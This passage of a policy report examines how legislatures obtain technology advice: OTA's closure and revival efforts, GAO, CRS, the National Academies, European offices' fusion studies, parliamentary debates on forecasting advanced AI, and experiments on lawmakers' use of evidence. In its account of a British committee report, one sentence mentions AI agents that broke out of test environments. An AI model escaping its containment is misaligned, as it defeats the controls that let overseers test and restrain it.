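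Gingrich also thought members could simply ask scientists. When a congressman made the same argument at a hearing, Blair answered that Congress needed something like a house inspector, an independent person who could judge the quality of all the available advice. The Safeguard debate supports Blair's view, because senators heard from eminent physicists but had no staff who could explain why two experts' estimates of how many missiles would survive were so far apart.

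The charge that OTA's defenders rebut least is that few members knew the agency. Ordinary members could not request a study, and Blair agrees that OTA's constituency was "largely vested in the committees". He recalls that about a third of the members in 1995 were new, and that they neither knew what OTA was nor thought it important.

### Useful to whom

Erica Goldman based her explanation of the closure on this weakness in an October 2026 essay for the Federation of American Scientists. She drew on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice influences decisions only if it is salient (it meets a user's need in time), credible (it is technically sound) and legitimate (it comes from a process that the people affected consider fair). In a 2003 paper, the Harvard group added that most efforts to improve one of the three "succeed at the expense of the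 others".

Extensive outside review made OTA's reports more credible but delayed them. Committee chairs and a board split evenly between the parties chose its studies, which reassured both parties but did not help a new member with an urgent question. A memo written overnight would have been relevant to that member, but nobody would have had time to check it.

OTA mattered to a few committees. That was enough to protect it while the same people ran those committees for years, but not when the leadership changed all at once. Goldman argues that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy "but never salience", and that it closed for lack of demand. "Never" is too strong, because the committee staff who turned to OTA over the Clean Air Act plainly found it useful, as did the members who quoted its polygraph study.

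Blair accepts much of this but also thinks the closure was symbolic. He says OTA received only about 1 percent of the legislative branch budget, but cutting it let Republicans claim to have eliminated an entire agency. Former congressman Robert Filner said much the same of Gingrich in a remark quoted in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*: "He had to cut something", and OTA had little political support. The budget figures fit this view. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on Packard's subcommittee, pointed out that the House bill was $26 million below its spending limit, so Packard could have kept all of OTA and still met the limit. Houghton's compromise would have cut OTA's cost by about a third, so leaders who only wanted to save money had little reason to fight it so hard.

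John Gibbons, OTA's longest-serving director, took a more partisan view. He warned in 2005 that a revived office would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". Blair thinks that is true of today's Congress but that the missile defense reports were not a major reason for the closure in 1995. Their disagreement is hard to settle, because a leader who disliked OTA's conclusions could have given duplication as the public reason for closing it. The Republican-majority House voted to keep OTA's work going, which suggests that party leaders mattered more than general hostility. Some Democrats supported a smaller OTA. Lee Hamilton of Indiana, who voted for Houghton's plan, called the downsizing of OTA and other agencies "worthwhile reforms" in *Congressional Reform* (1995).

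The symbolic and salience explanations explain different parts of the closure. The new majority's leaders were looking for an agency to close because they had promised cuts, and closing OTA did them little political harm because it had only a small group of users.

### GAO, CRS and the National Academies

Congress began to rebuild some of OTA's work in 2001, when it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on one trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technology, and GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by fingerprints, faces and other physical features. The National Academies brought together 35 outside experts for the study. The negotiators who wrote the spending bill wanted results by June 15, 2002, but GAO published the report in November.

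Funding and requests for GAO's technology assessments were irregular after that. In 2004 a Senate committee told GAO to carry out only those assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. GAO published none from 2006 through 2009 and none from 2012 through 2014. By April 2020 it had produced 16 assessments, including a broad study of artificial intelligence in 2018 and one on machine learning in drug development in 2019. OTA produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, although that total includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings.

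In January 2019, with Congress's encouragement, GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 people to 70 that year and eventually to between 100 and 140, which would match OTA's permanent staff. But assessments are only part of the team's job. It also audits federal science programs and writes guides to estimating the costs and schedules of large projects.

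CRS is larger, with about 600 employees in 2020, including some 320 analysts and attorneys, but its mission does not include assessing technologies. In 1999 it moved most of its science specialists into divisions for subjects such as energy and health. Blair thinks this diluted its coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it made their analysis more complete. The National Academies, a private nonprofit organization, usually conduct studies under contract with a federal agency. They recruit unpaid experts for each study and look for a consensus.

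| Who does the study | Who can ask | How long it takes | Does it forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (until 1995) | Committee chairs, OTA's board or its director | 26 months on average in OTA's internal review | Yes. The law required "early indications" of a technology's effects |
| GAO | Committees and members, or Congress through a law | About a year for the first assessment | Sometimes, through scenarios and judgments of how mature a technology is |
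| CRS | Any member or committee, and their staff | Hours to weeks, and several months for long reports | Not as a duty. Analysts rely mainly on published work |
| National Academies | Congress, usually through a law or a committee report | 18 months on average, plus six to nine for the contract | When a study's terms call for it |

None of the three successors has a legal duty to warn Congress early about a new technology. GAO still faces the old criticism that auditors mainly look backward. A 2018 Washington Post editorial described its culture as centered on audits and investigations, and the American Action Forum, a policy group, found that its reports offered few policy options. GAO's advantages include a reputation for careful work and, unlike the Academies, a place inside Congress.

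The Academies are also a poor substitute for OTA when experts disagree about a date or a probability. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2006 that they generally give Congress a consensus recommendation, while many members want the options with their pros and cons. In the drilling example, an Academies panel would have to persuade the two engineers who expected the casing to fail or record their dissent, while OTA did not need to do either. Outside bodies also have less power to get information. OTA's staff could not compel an agency to provide it, but its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The board never did, because members who chaired committees could press a reluctant agency themselves.

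Political opposition to GAO can also threaten the technology team inside it. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut in GAO's funding, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). The committee's vote alone could not make the cut law, but a cut of that size would have threatened the technology team along with the auditors, whatever members thought of the team's reports.

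Congress also gets technical help from outside these agencies. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), describes fellowships such as TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and lobbyists for AI companies who circulate draft bills. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), which policy groups sent to congressional leaders in November, argues that the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and CRS would keep them from replacing OTA. The signers were arguing for OTA's return and named no GAO or CRS report that had fallen short.

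### The 2019 study

In 2018 Congress told the Congressional Research Service to hire outside experts to study whether lawmakers needed a separate office for science advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management, published its report in October 2019. Its panel found that Congress had become less able to use advice as its need for advice grew. The number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the 1979–80 and 2015–16 Congresses.

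The panel recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The advisor would help committees recruit scientific staff and would look for coming issues in "horizon scans", reports of 20 to 60 pages that estimate when new developments might arrive. These scans were the part of the proposal closest to forecasting. The panel noted that no agency claimed responsibility for such reports, though GAO had done some similar work.

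The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, even though Congress had asked about a separate office. Michael McCord, a panel member, testified that he doubted Congress would sustain a revived OTA because it had declined to restore the office for 25 years. He added that the panel did not think revival was a terrible idea. His doubt is reasonable, but it concerns politics, not whether OTA would do the job better than GAO. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, complained that the panel had not explained how the advisor would choose topics or what powers the advisor's office would have. They also questioned whether GAO's culture could adapt to OTA's kind of work, especially horizon scanning.

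The panel's emphasis on staff is persuasive. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center concluded the same year that the main problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. A new office would not close that gap if nobody on the committees had time to read its reports.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Holt began the campaign to revive OTA in 2001 with a bill to authorize $20 million a year, which attracted 87 cosponsors but did not pass. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against his amendment to give GAO $30 million for a science and technology center, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Hillary Clinton included reviving OTA in her 2007 presidential platform, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers May Revive Technology Office* (2007), and the Republican senator Chuck Hagel proposed $25 million a year for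 it. Dozens of scientific, environmental and labor groups asked for OTA funding in 2010.

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, then sought a smaller sum, $2.5 million, in a 2016 amendment that the House rejected by 179 to 223. A 2018 version failed by 195 to 217, largely along party lines, according to Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). After Democrats won the House, its appropriators included $6 million in their bill for fiscal 2020, but the final law provided nothing.

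In September 2019 Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills that addressed the old complaints. The bills would have let any member request a study and let staff give quick briefings and help with legislation without the board's review. Neither left committee. Sponsors from both parties introduced another bill in October 2026, according to the R Street Institute.

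Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could restart OTA by providing money and appointing a board. It did something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies how the government makes rules and decisions. Congress stopped funding that agency in 1995 too, then revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

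## How European parliaments get advice on new technologies

While members of Congress argued about reviving OTA, several European parliaments kept offices partly modeled on it. The offices differ mainly in who writes the advice. Parliamentary staff write it in Britain, a contracted research institute writes it in Germany, and the members themselves write it in France. The European Parliament relies mostly on outside researchers hired by a panel of its members.

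### Four ways to organize the work

A group of British parliamentarians created the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. Bennett (2026), who runs it, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* that its 13 permanent staff can produce about 30 major briefings a year. Members, their staff and committee teams can suggest topics. POST staff draw up a shortlist and discuss it with a board of MPs, peers and outside scientists. A doctoral student on a 13-week placement usually drafts the briefing under supervision, interviewing at most 15 people and writing no more than 3,600 words. Outside reviewers, including the government department concerned, then have ten working days to comment.

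POST gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own. In the drilling example, POST would tell members in its briefing that most of the engineers expected a plant if the funding came and that two expected the casing to fail, but it would not judge whose calculations were better.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has hired researchers in Karlsruhe since 1990 to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB, from its German initials). The Bundestag's research committee commissions the studies and accepts them before publication, but the researchers write them. Unlike POST's staff, they can call a claim weak and set out policy options.

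France's parliament created its technology advice office, OPECST, by law in 1983, with 18 members from each chamber. For each report, two or more members, usually from rival parties, question experts, write the text with help from staff and ask their colleagues to adopt it. The European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, dates from 1987. Its members choose from topics that committees and other members propose, and the parliament's research service supervises the contractors who study them.

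| Office | Who asks | Who writes | How long it takes | How expert disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST (Britain) | Members, their staff and committees | Staff and doctoral students | Three to six months | As a range of views, without a verdict |
| TAB (Germany) | Bundestag committees | Researchers under contract | About a year for a 2002 fusion study, ten working weeks for a 2024 one | As the author's own assessment, sometimes with options |
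| OPECST (France) | Committees, or the office itself | Members of parliament | Seven months for a recent four-page note | In published hearings, and in the members' vote |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Members and committees | Mostly outside researchers | Several months or longer | As each study's authors judge it |

All four offices have outlasted several changes of majority. Party balance probably helped, though Congress closed OTA despite its evenly divided board. POST may be safer because it is small and belongs to the House of Commons research service, so closing it would save little money and earn politicians little credit. The Bundestag could let TAB's contract expire, but has kept the office under governments led by each main party. Elsewhere in Europe, the Flemish Parliament closed its technology institute in 2012, and Denmark stopped funding its Board of Technology at about the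 same time.

### Germany's two fusion studies

In 2001 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB how far fusion had come and whether it would ever be a useful source of energy. Grunwald, Grünwald and colleagues (2002), in *Thermonuclear fusion*, reported that fusion researchers planned an international test reactor called ITER, followed by a demonstration plant called DEMO and a first commercial reactor in about 2050. Reaching that point would cost roughly €60–80 billion worldwide. They also noted that researchers had repeatedly underestimated the difficulties over almost 50 years, so the date had become a "moving target".

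The team also warned that it could hardly judge the numbers, because they came from fusion researchers who might be engaging in wishful thinking and it could find no independent expertise. TAB partly addressed this by relying heavily on a study by a Swiss engineering firm, Basler & Hofmann, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Gutachten und Sachstandsbericht "Kernfusion"* (2002). Engineers from outside the field could check the reasoning, but they still had to use the researchers' data.

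TAB gave the Bundestag three options. It could continue the program as the fusion researchers wanted. It could order a thorough evaluation by outside experts, which might set criteria for ending the program if the forecast date kept moving. Or it could stop trying to build a power station as fast as possible and return to basic research, much as the US Congress had done in 1996. The second option would have given the Bundestag a rule for what to do when a forecast failed, which the US fusion law of 1980 lacked. The committee accepted the report on March 13, 2002. Germany went on supporting ITER, which was close to the first option and required no new decision.

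The committee took up fusion again in September 2023, when it held a hearing on a motion by the opposition Christian Democrats to strengthen fusion research. Each party group had five minutes for both its questions and the experts' answers, according to the German Bundestag's transcript. The hearing dealt mainly with the opportunities, so the committee asked TAB to study what researchers still did not know.

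The German Bundestag's *Auf dem Weg zu einem möglichen Kernfusionskraftwerk* (2024) contains a study by Reinhard Grünwald, who had worked on the 2002 report. He had ten working weeks and interviewed ten experts. He assumed that physicists would soon sustain a plasma that produced energy, and asked what other obstacles there were to building a power station. One was the supply of tritium, the scarcer of the two fuels. The world's civilian supply was enough for ITER but perhaps not for DEMO, and opening new sources would take at least ten years. Power stations would have to make more tritium than they used, with technology that engineers had barely tested. Grünwald wrote that start-ups often promised electricity within eight to ten years but often ignored the central technical problems.

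According to Table.Media's *Nuclear fusion* (2025), Grünwald concluded that fusion plants would come only in the second half of the century. The expected date had slipped again, from about 2050 to some time after it. Grünwald was open about his main assumption, which makes the forecast more useful because readers can see that the obstacles would remain even if the physics went well. But like OTA, he gave no probability for the date.

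TAB designed the short format to be quick, but the Bundestag lost most of the time it saved. The project ran from December 2023 to March 2024, according to *Towards a possible fusion power plant*, an entry in the database of EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology offices. That March, Grünwald (2024) gave a talk under nearly the same title at Austria's central bank in Vienna. The committee signed the study's preface on December 6, 2024, and the study became public on January 9, 2025. Committee members may have seen drafts in the meantime, but most of the Bundestag had to wait for publication.

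The next day, in *Critical remarks on the current TAB report on nuclear fusion*, the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (2025) complained of errors, inaccuracies and inconsistencies. Its director, Sibylle Günter, said a science press service had sent the institute an advance copy on December 6, the day the committee signed. The institute returned comments on December 12, and the press service passed them to TAB. The institute runs Germany's best-known fusion experiment, so it had a stake in how the Bundestag saw the field. But OTA would have sent such a critic a draft earlier and given its board a list of the main objections with OTA's answers. The committee endorsed the TAB study before it could weigh this dispute.

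Members of five parties, in government and in opposition, signed the preface, which called the study a sound basis for parliament's work. Politicians remained enthusiastic about fusion, and in April 2025 the parties forming Germany's next government agreed to aim for the world's first fusion reactor to be built in Germany. That goal doesn't contradict Grünwald, since the first reactor could still be built after 2050, but it doesn't make clear to voters that they may have to wait that long.

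### A tied vote in Paris

The French system has the advantage that some members of parliament come to know the subject well, but the other members can block the result. In September 2025 the chair of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee asked OPECST about the risks of neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide. The office focused its inquiry on acetamiprid, which France bans but the European Union allows until 2033.

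Emeric Salmon of the far-right National Rally and Michaël Weber, a Socialist senator, drew on about 80 studies and agreed on a four-page note with four recommendations. When they presented it on April 30, 2026, the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, objected that it mentioned traces of the chemical in soil and water without giving the doses. He also thought the note consistently presented scientific uncertainty as bad news. Weber answered that the figures were in the footnotes and accused colleagues of stalling. A senator had recently proposed a bill to allow a related pesticide on beet seeds. The members' vote was tied six to six, so the note failed, according to the minutes in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026).

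Piednoir's point about the doses was reasonable, because few readers would look for them in 14 pages of notes. But six of the office's 36 members had voted against the finished answer, which kept it from the committee that asked for it. In Britain, the head of POST approves each briefing for publication, without a vote by members.

### How much members use the work

The best figures on use come from Britain, mostly from POST itself. In its 2009 survey of 52 randomly selected parliamentarians, 90 percent said they used its work to inform debates, and half used it in select committees, which examine government policy. Only 4 percent of MPs and 13 percent of peers said they would not use POST at all, which probably means one MP and three peers. According to EPTA, over 80 percent had used POST's briefings more than once in the past year. These answers show that members knew and liked POST, though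 people tend to overstate how much they read. Few members of Congress could have said they knew and liked OTA in 1995.

Bennett reports that 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings cited POST's work from January to July 2025. Members also use it in private meetings that leave no record, so they use it more than this count shows. But citations are a weak sign of influence, as they were for OTA. Bennett says that committees mainly take facts from POST's briefings to support their recommendations and "build their case".

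Committees also use POST to choose subjects for inquiries and to find witnesses. This probably matters more, since a committee that has heard of the two skeptical engineers can invite them. In the first half of 2025, POST helped members and staff reach outside experts more than 200 times.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

Among these offices, OPECST has asked most directly how fast AI will improve. Its November 2024 report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, described AI as the object of both irrational fears and excessive expectations. At a hearing on April 2, 2026 (*Compte rendu n° 222*), Alexandre Sabatou, a National Rally deputy, asked the witnesses whether progress would hit a ceiling. He reminded them that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had disagreed about this in 2024. LeCun had expected advances to become much smaller, while Bengio had thought that artificial general intelligence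 (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, could arrive very soon.

The witnesses' accounts of the previous year counted heavily against LeCun's forecast. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said that language models had risen from primary school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, said that in mathematics they had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher. But no witness on the technical progress panel gave a date or a probability for AGI, and Laurent Simon, a computer scientist from Bordeaux, warned that nobody in 2018 could have predicted the AI of 2026.

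On the day of the pesticide vote, the office unanimously adopted seven recommendations on AI. In one of them, members acknowledged that the future of AI was hard to predict and called for a wide range of basic research. That is sensible when it is unclear which technique will succeed, but it doesn't help legislators decide how soon to act. The members who presented the conclusions did not address the dispute between LeCun and Bengio. One of them, Senator Corinne Narassiguin, admitted that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete.

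British parliamentarians have heard a similar mix of views. LeCun spoke in January 2026 to an informal cross-party group on AI, according to the law firm CMS (2026), which sits on the group's advisory board. The House of Lords debated the dangers of advanced AI twice that month. On January 8 one peer feared that there might be "a window of only, say, five years" to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Nobody could check that forecast, because the peer did not define an event or give a probability.

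In the second debate, on January 29, Lord Tarassenko recommended a definition from Google DeepMind that ranks AI on five levels by comparing it with human abilities (speech on Parallel Parliament). Such definitions would let members agree afterwards whether a forecast had come true. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, rejected a call for an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She argued that Britain would protect itself best by becoming a leader in AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

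The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, began its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. It also questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has written a book on superintelligence. On September 14, 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called for an AI bill and a new regulator without settling any of these disputes.

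The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in the announcement that AI was moving so fast that its impact was "hard to accurately predict", but that Britain was clearly unprepared. In its summary, the committee does not mention superintelligence and bases its case on harms that are already happening, such as sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition without consent. A member who agreed with LeCun could therefore support the bill as readily as one who agreed with Bengio. But the summary gives members who agree with Bengio little guidance on what to do before much more capable systems arrive.

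The UK government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to agree on international principles before passing a British AI law.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt more directly with the most capable models. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026, listed ten gaps in British rules. For instance, the government's AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' consent, and ministers lack the power to halt a dangerous release. The committee's proposals do not depend on a predicted date either. It pointed to AI agents that had already broken out of test environments, and it wanted powers that would be useful whenever the next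 such incident came.

The committee was less careful with a forecast of AI's benefits. It cited an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. It converted only the top of that range into money, reporting up to £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. By the same arithmetic, the bottom of the range gives about £12 billion and £120 billion. The committee's sentence is accurate because it includes the words "up to", but an MP who quotes £400 billion in a debate will be using the most favorable end of the forecast.

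## What experiments show about how lawmakers use evidence

The main evidence on how members use OTA's and POST's work comes from citation counts and reader surveys, which cannot show whether advice changed a decision. Some researchers have therefore given information to randomly chosen officials and compared their choices with those of officials who did not get it. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a clear difference in their choices is probably an effect of the information. Some of these officials were legislators, but others were mayors or civil servants, who decide under different pressures.

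### Briefings in a state legislature

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes the experiment closest to OTA's work, which took place in a Southern state legislature that Zelizer has kept anonymous. He worked as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus and offered private briefings to 76 of the 99 representatives in the lower house. For each member, he picked four bills at random from a set of 16 to help veterans. A one-page report on the problem, the cost and the changes to the law guided each conversation.

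Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills Zelizer had told them about and 8.1 percent of those he had not. The gap was 5.0 percentage points after he adjusted for differences among bills and members. That is a large increase relative to the starting rate, but it amounts to one extra cosponsorship for every 20 bills he explained, and cosponsoring a bill commits a member to much less than funding it.

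The briefings mostly influenced members who often cosponsored the sponsor's other bills, and had hardly any effect on members who had little in common with the sponsor. This pattern is weaker evidence than the overall effect because Zelizer could not assign members' sympathies at random, but it suggests that the briefings helped members act on leanings they already had.

Zelizer pointed out a drafting error in one bill. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but members who had heard about the flawed version were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. Zelizer singled out this bill after seeing the results, so it is only a hint that an early objection can keep reducing support after the problem is fixed.

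Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later and used both years to study what members learn from one another. Most members shared office suites. Briefing only a member's officemate raised the member's rate of cosponsorship by 3.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for briefing only the member. The officemate effect appeared almost entirely on bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members ask a colleague when they have to vote. Members often choose friends as officemates, so a random colleague might have had less influence. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a related study, in which lawmakers began taking cues from colleagues who had become better informed by moving to the relevant committee.

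The second year also tested whether the messenger mattered. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave some members the same information that the caucus staffer gave others (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). He knew the legislature well and met nearly all the members on his list in person, but he had no detectable effect on cosponsorship. The staffer raised it by about four points. The unadjusted gap was over ten points, but the staffer happened to have two especially popular bills.

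The same researchers ran three more experiments in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research summaries to legislators and asked them to tweet their support. None had a measurable effect, although a legislator might agree with a lobbyist and still not tweet. Camp and colleagues suspect that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates. That is plausible, but the direct comparison involved one staffer and one campaigner, so differences between those two people could also explain the result.

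In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills chosen at random. The discussions raised support for those bills, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Members were less likely to back an undiscussed bill from the other party, even when their voting records resembled the sponsor's, but discussion almost eliminated this difference. Zelizer deliberately chose topics with broad support in both parties, so the result may not hold once party leaders have taken opposing positions.

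### Evidence that members do not want to hear

Political scientists at Aarhus University tested how politicians read figures that conflict with their views. They showed 954 Danish politicians figures on how two suppliers of a public service had performed and asked which had done better, a question with one correct answer. When the researchers labeled the suppliers public and private, politicians tended to misread results that went against their preference for one or the other. The pattern was the same for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and ordinary voters did about as badly, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*.

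When politicians saw more figures, they relied more on their prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected them to read the figures more accurately. This was a survey exercise in which a wrong answer had no consequences, and a council with staff and a budget to defend might read the same figures more carefully. Still, the result is evidence against expecting a longer report to settle a dispute in which members have already taken sides.

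The two parties in the US Congress also use different evidence. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (April 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang matched 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents with the scientific papers they cited. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the next Congress.

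Furnas and colleagues also found that the parties rarely cited the same papers. Only 5 to 6 percent had citations from both sides, about half the share expected if party made no difference. Many papers had only one citation, which makes overlap impossible, but the gap remained among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice. Both parties had cited 31 percent of those, compared with an expected 59 percent. Different agendas did not fully explain the gap either. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each wrote about the minimum wage, and only one of the 62 papers they cited between them appeared in both groups' work. The left-leaning group cited work on who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the other cited mostly work on lost jobs.

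A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found a 6.7 percent overlap in the science the two parties cited, against 14.1 percent expected by chance. The gap was narrower in congressional documents alone, where the overlap was 14.9 percent against an expected 20.8 percent. Overlap was more common in economics than on gender or race, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*. In that article, Furnas said the parties have different goals for tax policy but cite some of the same economists.

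These are counts of public citations, not experiments, so they show what committees chose to display. Because the documents include witnesses' written statements, part of the difference may come from whom the majority invited. Republican members may also read science that never appears in a hearing record.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 congressional staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals. Among them, 61 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans rated the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy. Congress named the Academies as one of the bodies that could replace OTA, but the survey suggests that Republicans would now trust a report from them much less than Democrats would.

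### What mayors did with research

Officials who run governments can act on evidence without persuading a majority first. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments conducted with Brazil's national association of municipalities. In one, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a preschool program would raise children's test scores in their own town. They could then spend lottery tickets to learn the result of a real study, and afterwards gave a new estimate.

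Nearly all participants were willing to pay something. On average, their new estimates put about a third of the weight on the study and two-thirds on their earlier belief. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, and in a follow-up survey most of those who preferred a large study mentioned its precision. But 28 percent did not change their estimates at all, and 15 percent moved in the opposite direction from the evidence. Some of these results occurred because the tablet accepted answers only in coarse steps.

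Unlike the Danish researchers, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favored results that confirmed their views. The most likely reason is that a preschool program's effect on test scores was less divisive among mayors than the choice between public and private services is among Danish parties. The Brazilian officials also saw one clearly stated number, while the Danish politicians had to interpret figures for themselves.

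In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on studies of reminder letters to taxpayers. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a town sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent. The invitation raised adoption by only about four points because most invited mayors did not attend.

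Of these studies, this one provides the strongest evidence that research changed what a government did, because it measured policy and not just opinions or signatures. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the session also told mayors how to write them, so some may have responded more to the practical advice than to the research. A legislator deciding on a billion-dollar program needs colleagues, committees and appropriators to agree, and the Brazilian experiment did not test whether research affects decisions of that kind.

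### Do officials understand ranges?

The Brazilian officials saw only a single estimate from each study, so we can learn little from their answers about how people handle uncertainty. The best evidence on that comes from Vivalt and Coville's *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), which surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government officials such as program officers and ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. No group consisted of legislators.

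The participants spread probability across 15 ranges of possible effects to estimate how much a program would raise school enrollment. They then saw hypothetical results from two studies. Some saw results with narrow confidence intervals, which indicate a precise measurement, and others saw wide intervals or none. Afterward, all participants spread their probabilities again.

Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner who weighs new evidence by its precision. If *V* is the variance, or spread, of a person's earlier belief and *W* is the variance of the new evidence, the weight on the new evidence should be

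*k* = *V* / (*V* + *W*)

and the new estimate is (1 − *k*) times the old one plus *k* times the new evidence.

In the drilling example, suppose a senator expects a pilot plant around 2050, with a standard deviation of 10 years. If an equally uncertain forecast gives 2040, the weight is one half and the senator should now expect 2045. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 20 years, the weight falls to one fifth and the answer should be 2048. A senator who ignores the width of the forecast would say the same year in both cases. (The arithmetic leaves out the chance that the plant never opens, which the two skeptical engineers would consider the main point.)

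Participants adjusted too little for the width of confidence intervals and gave more weight to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after reading six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect about 9 percent larger than an ideal reasoner would, and would put it in a range 31 percent too narrow. The evidence on width was noisy, and in some tests it was too weak to rule out chance. The officials were not clearly more biased than the researchers, but they started with more optimistic and confident beliefs despite knowing less about the programs.

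Participants did take uncertainty into account, however. In another part of the survey, they divided a small amount of real aid money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. That is a sensible response to a weak forecast, and it resembles the Buchsbaum panel's 1980 advice to wait for results before spending heavily on fusion engineering.

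Few participants reduced their beliefs to a single figure. They put all the probability in one or two of the 15 ranges in only about 7 percent of their first answers. People who attend World Bank workshops on evaluation are unusually comfortable with numbers, and these participants had just watched a video on how to use the sliders. Still, the results suggest that officials can express a spread when they are asked for one. They are rarely asked for one when writing laws or making political speeches. President Carter's statement on the fusion act and the British committee's £400 billion figure each gave only part of a forecast that someone had written down in full.

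People also responded more appropriately to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them the number of participants in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval, and a fuller description of the spread made them more responsive to new information. Other researchers whom Vivalt and Coville cite had some success with group discussion, decision aids and training in statistics. A committee might therefore grasp "seven of nine engineers" more easily than an interval around 2040. However, nobody tested this in these experiments, and a count of experts is not the same as a study's sample size.

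### How well the findings fit the historical cases

The finding that trusted messengers matter fits the historical record best. Committee staff from both parties asked OTA's analysts to work through clauses of the Clean Air Act, much as members in the experiment responded to a caucus staffer. Senator Kennedy's change of mind in 1977 fits less well, because he heard about K-12 largely from opponents of his bill, and Camp and colleagues might have expected him to ignore them. But some of those opponents had signed the original warning, so he had better reasons to trust them than legislators have to trust most lobbyists.

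Zelizer found that his briefings strengthened support among sympathetic members more than they converted opponents, and OTA's study seems to have done the same for the polygraph law.

It is less clear whether members respond more when information comes early. OTA's genetics report came too late to affect the 1977 bills, and committees call more researchers as witnesses when they don't yet have a bill to consider. Camp and colleagues think expertise may matter more during drafting, since their lobbyists approached legislators after the text was largely settled. But neither they nor Zelizer compared early briefings with late ones. The case for early advice therefore rests on historical examples, and the subjects Congress took up early also differed in other ways from those it took up late.

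The evidence on party positions is stronger but indirect. Information changed decisions about veterans' benefits and tax reminders, which had not divided the parties, while the Danish politicians misread figures on a question that did divide them. This is consistent with the Safeguard debate, in which two years of argument over survival percentages brought the sides no closer. But party positions don't fully explain that disagreement, because even unbiased readers could not have known what the Soviet Union would build.

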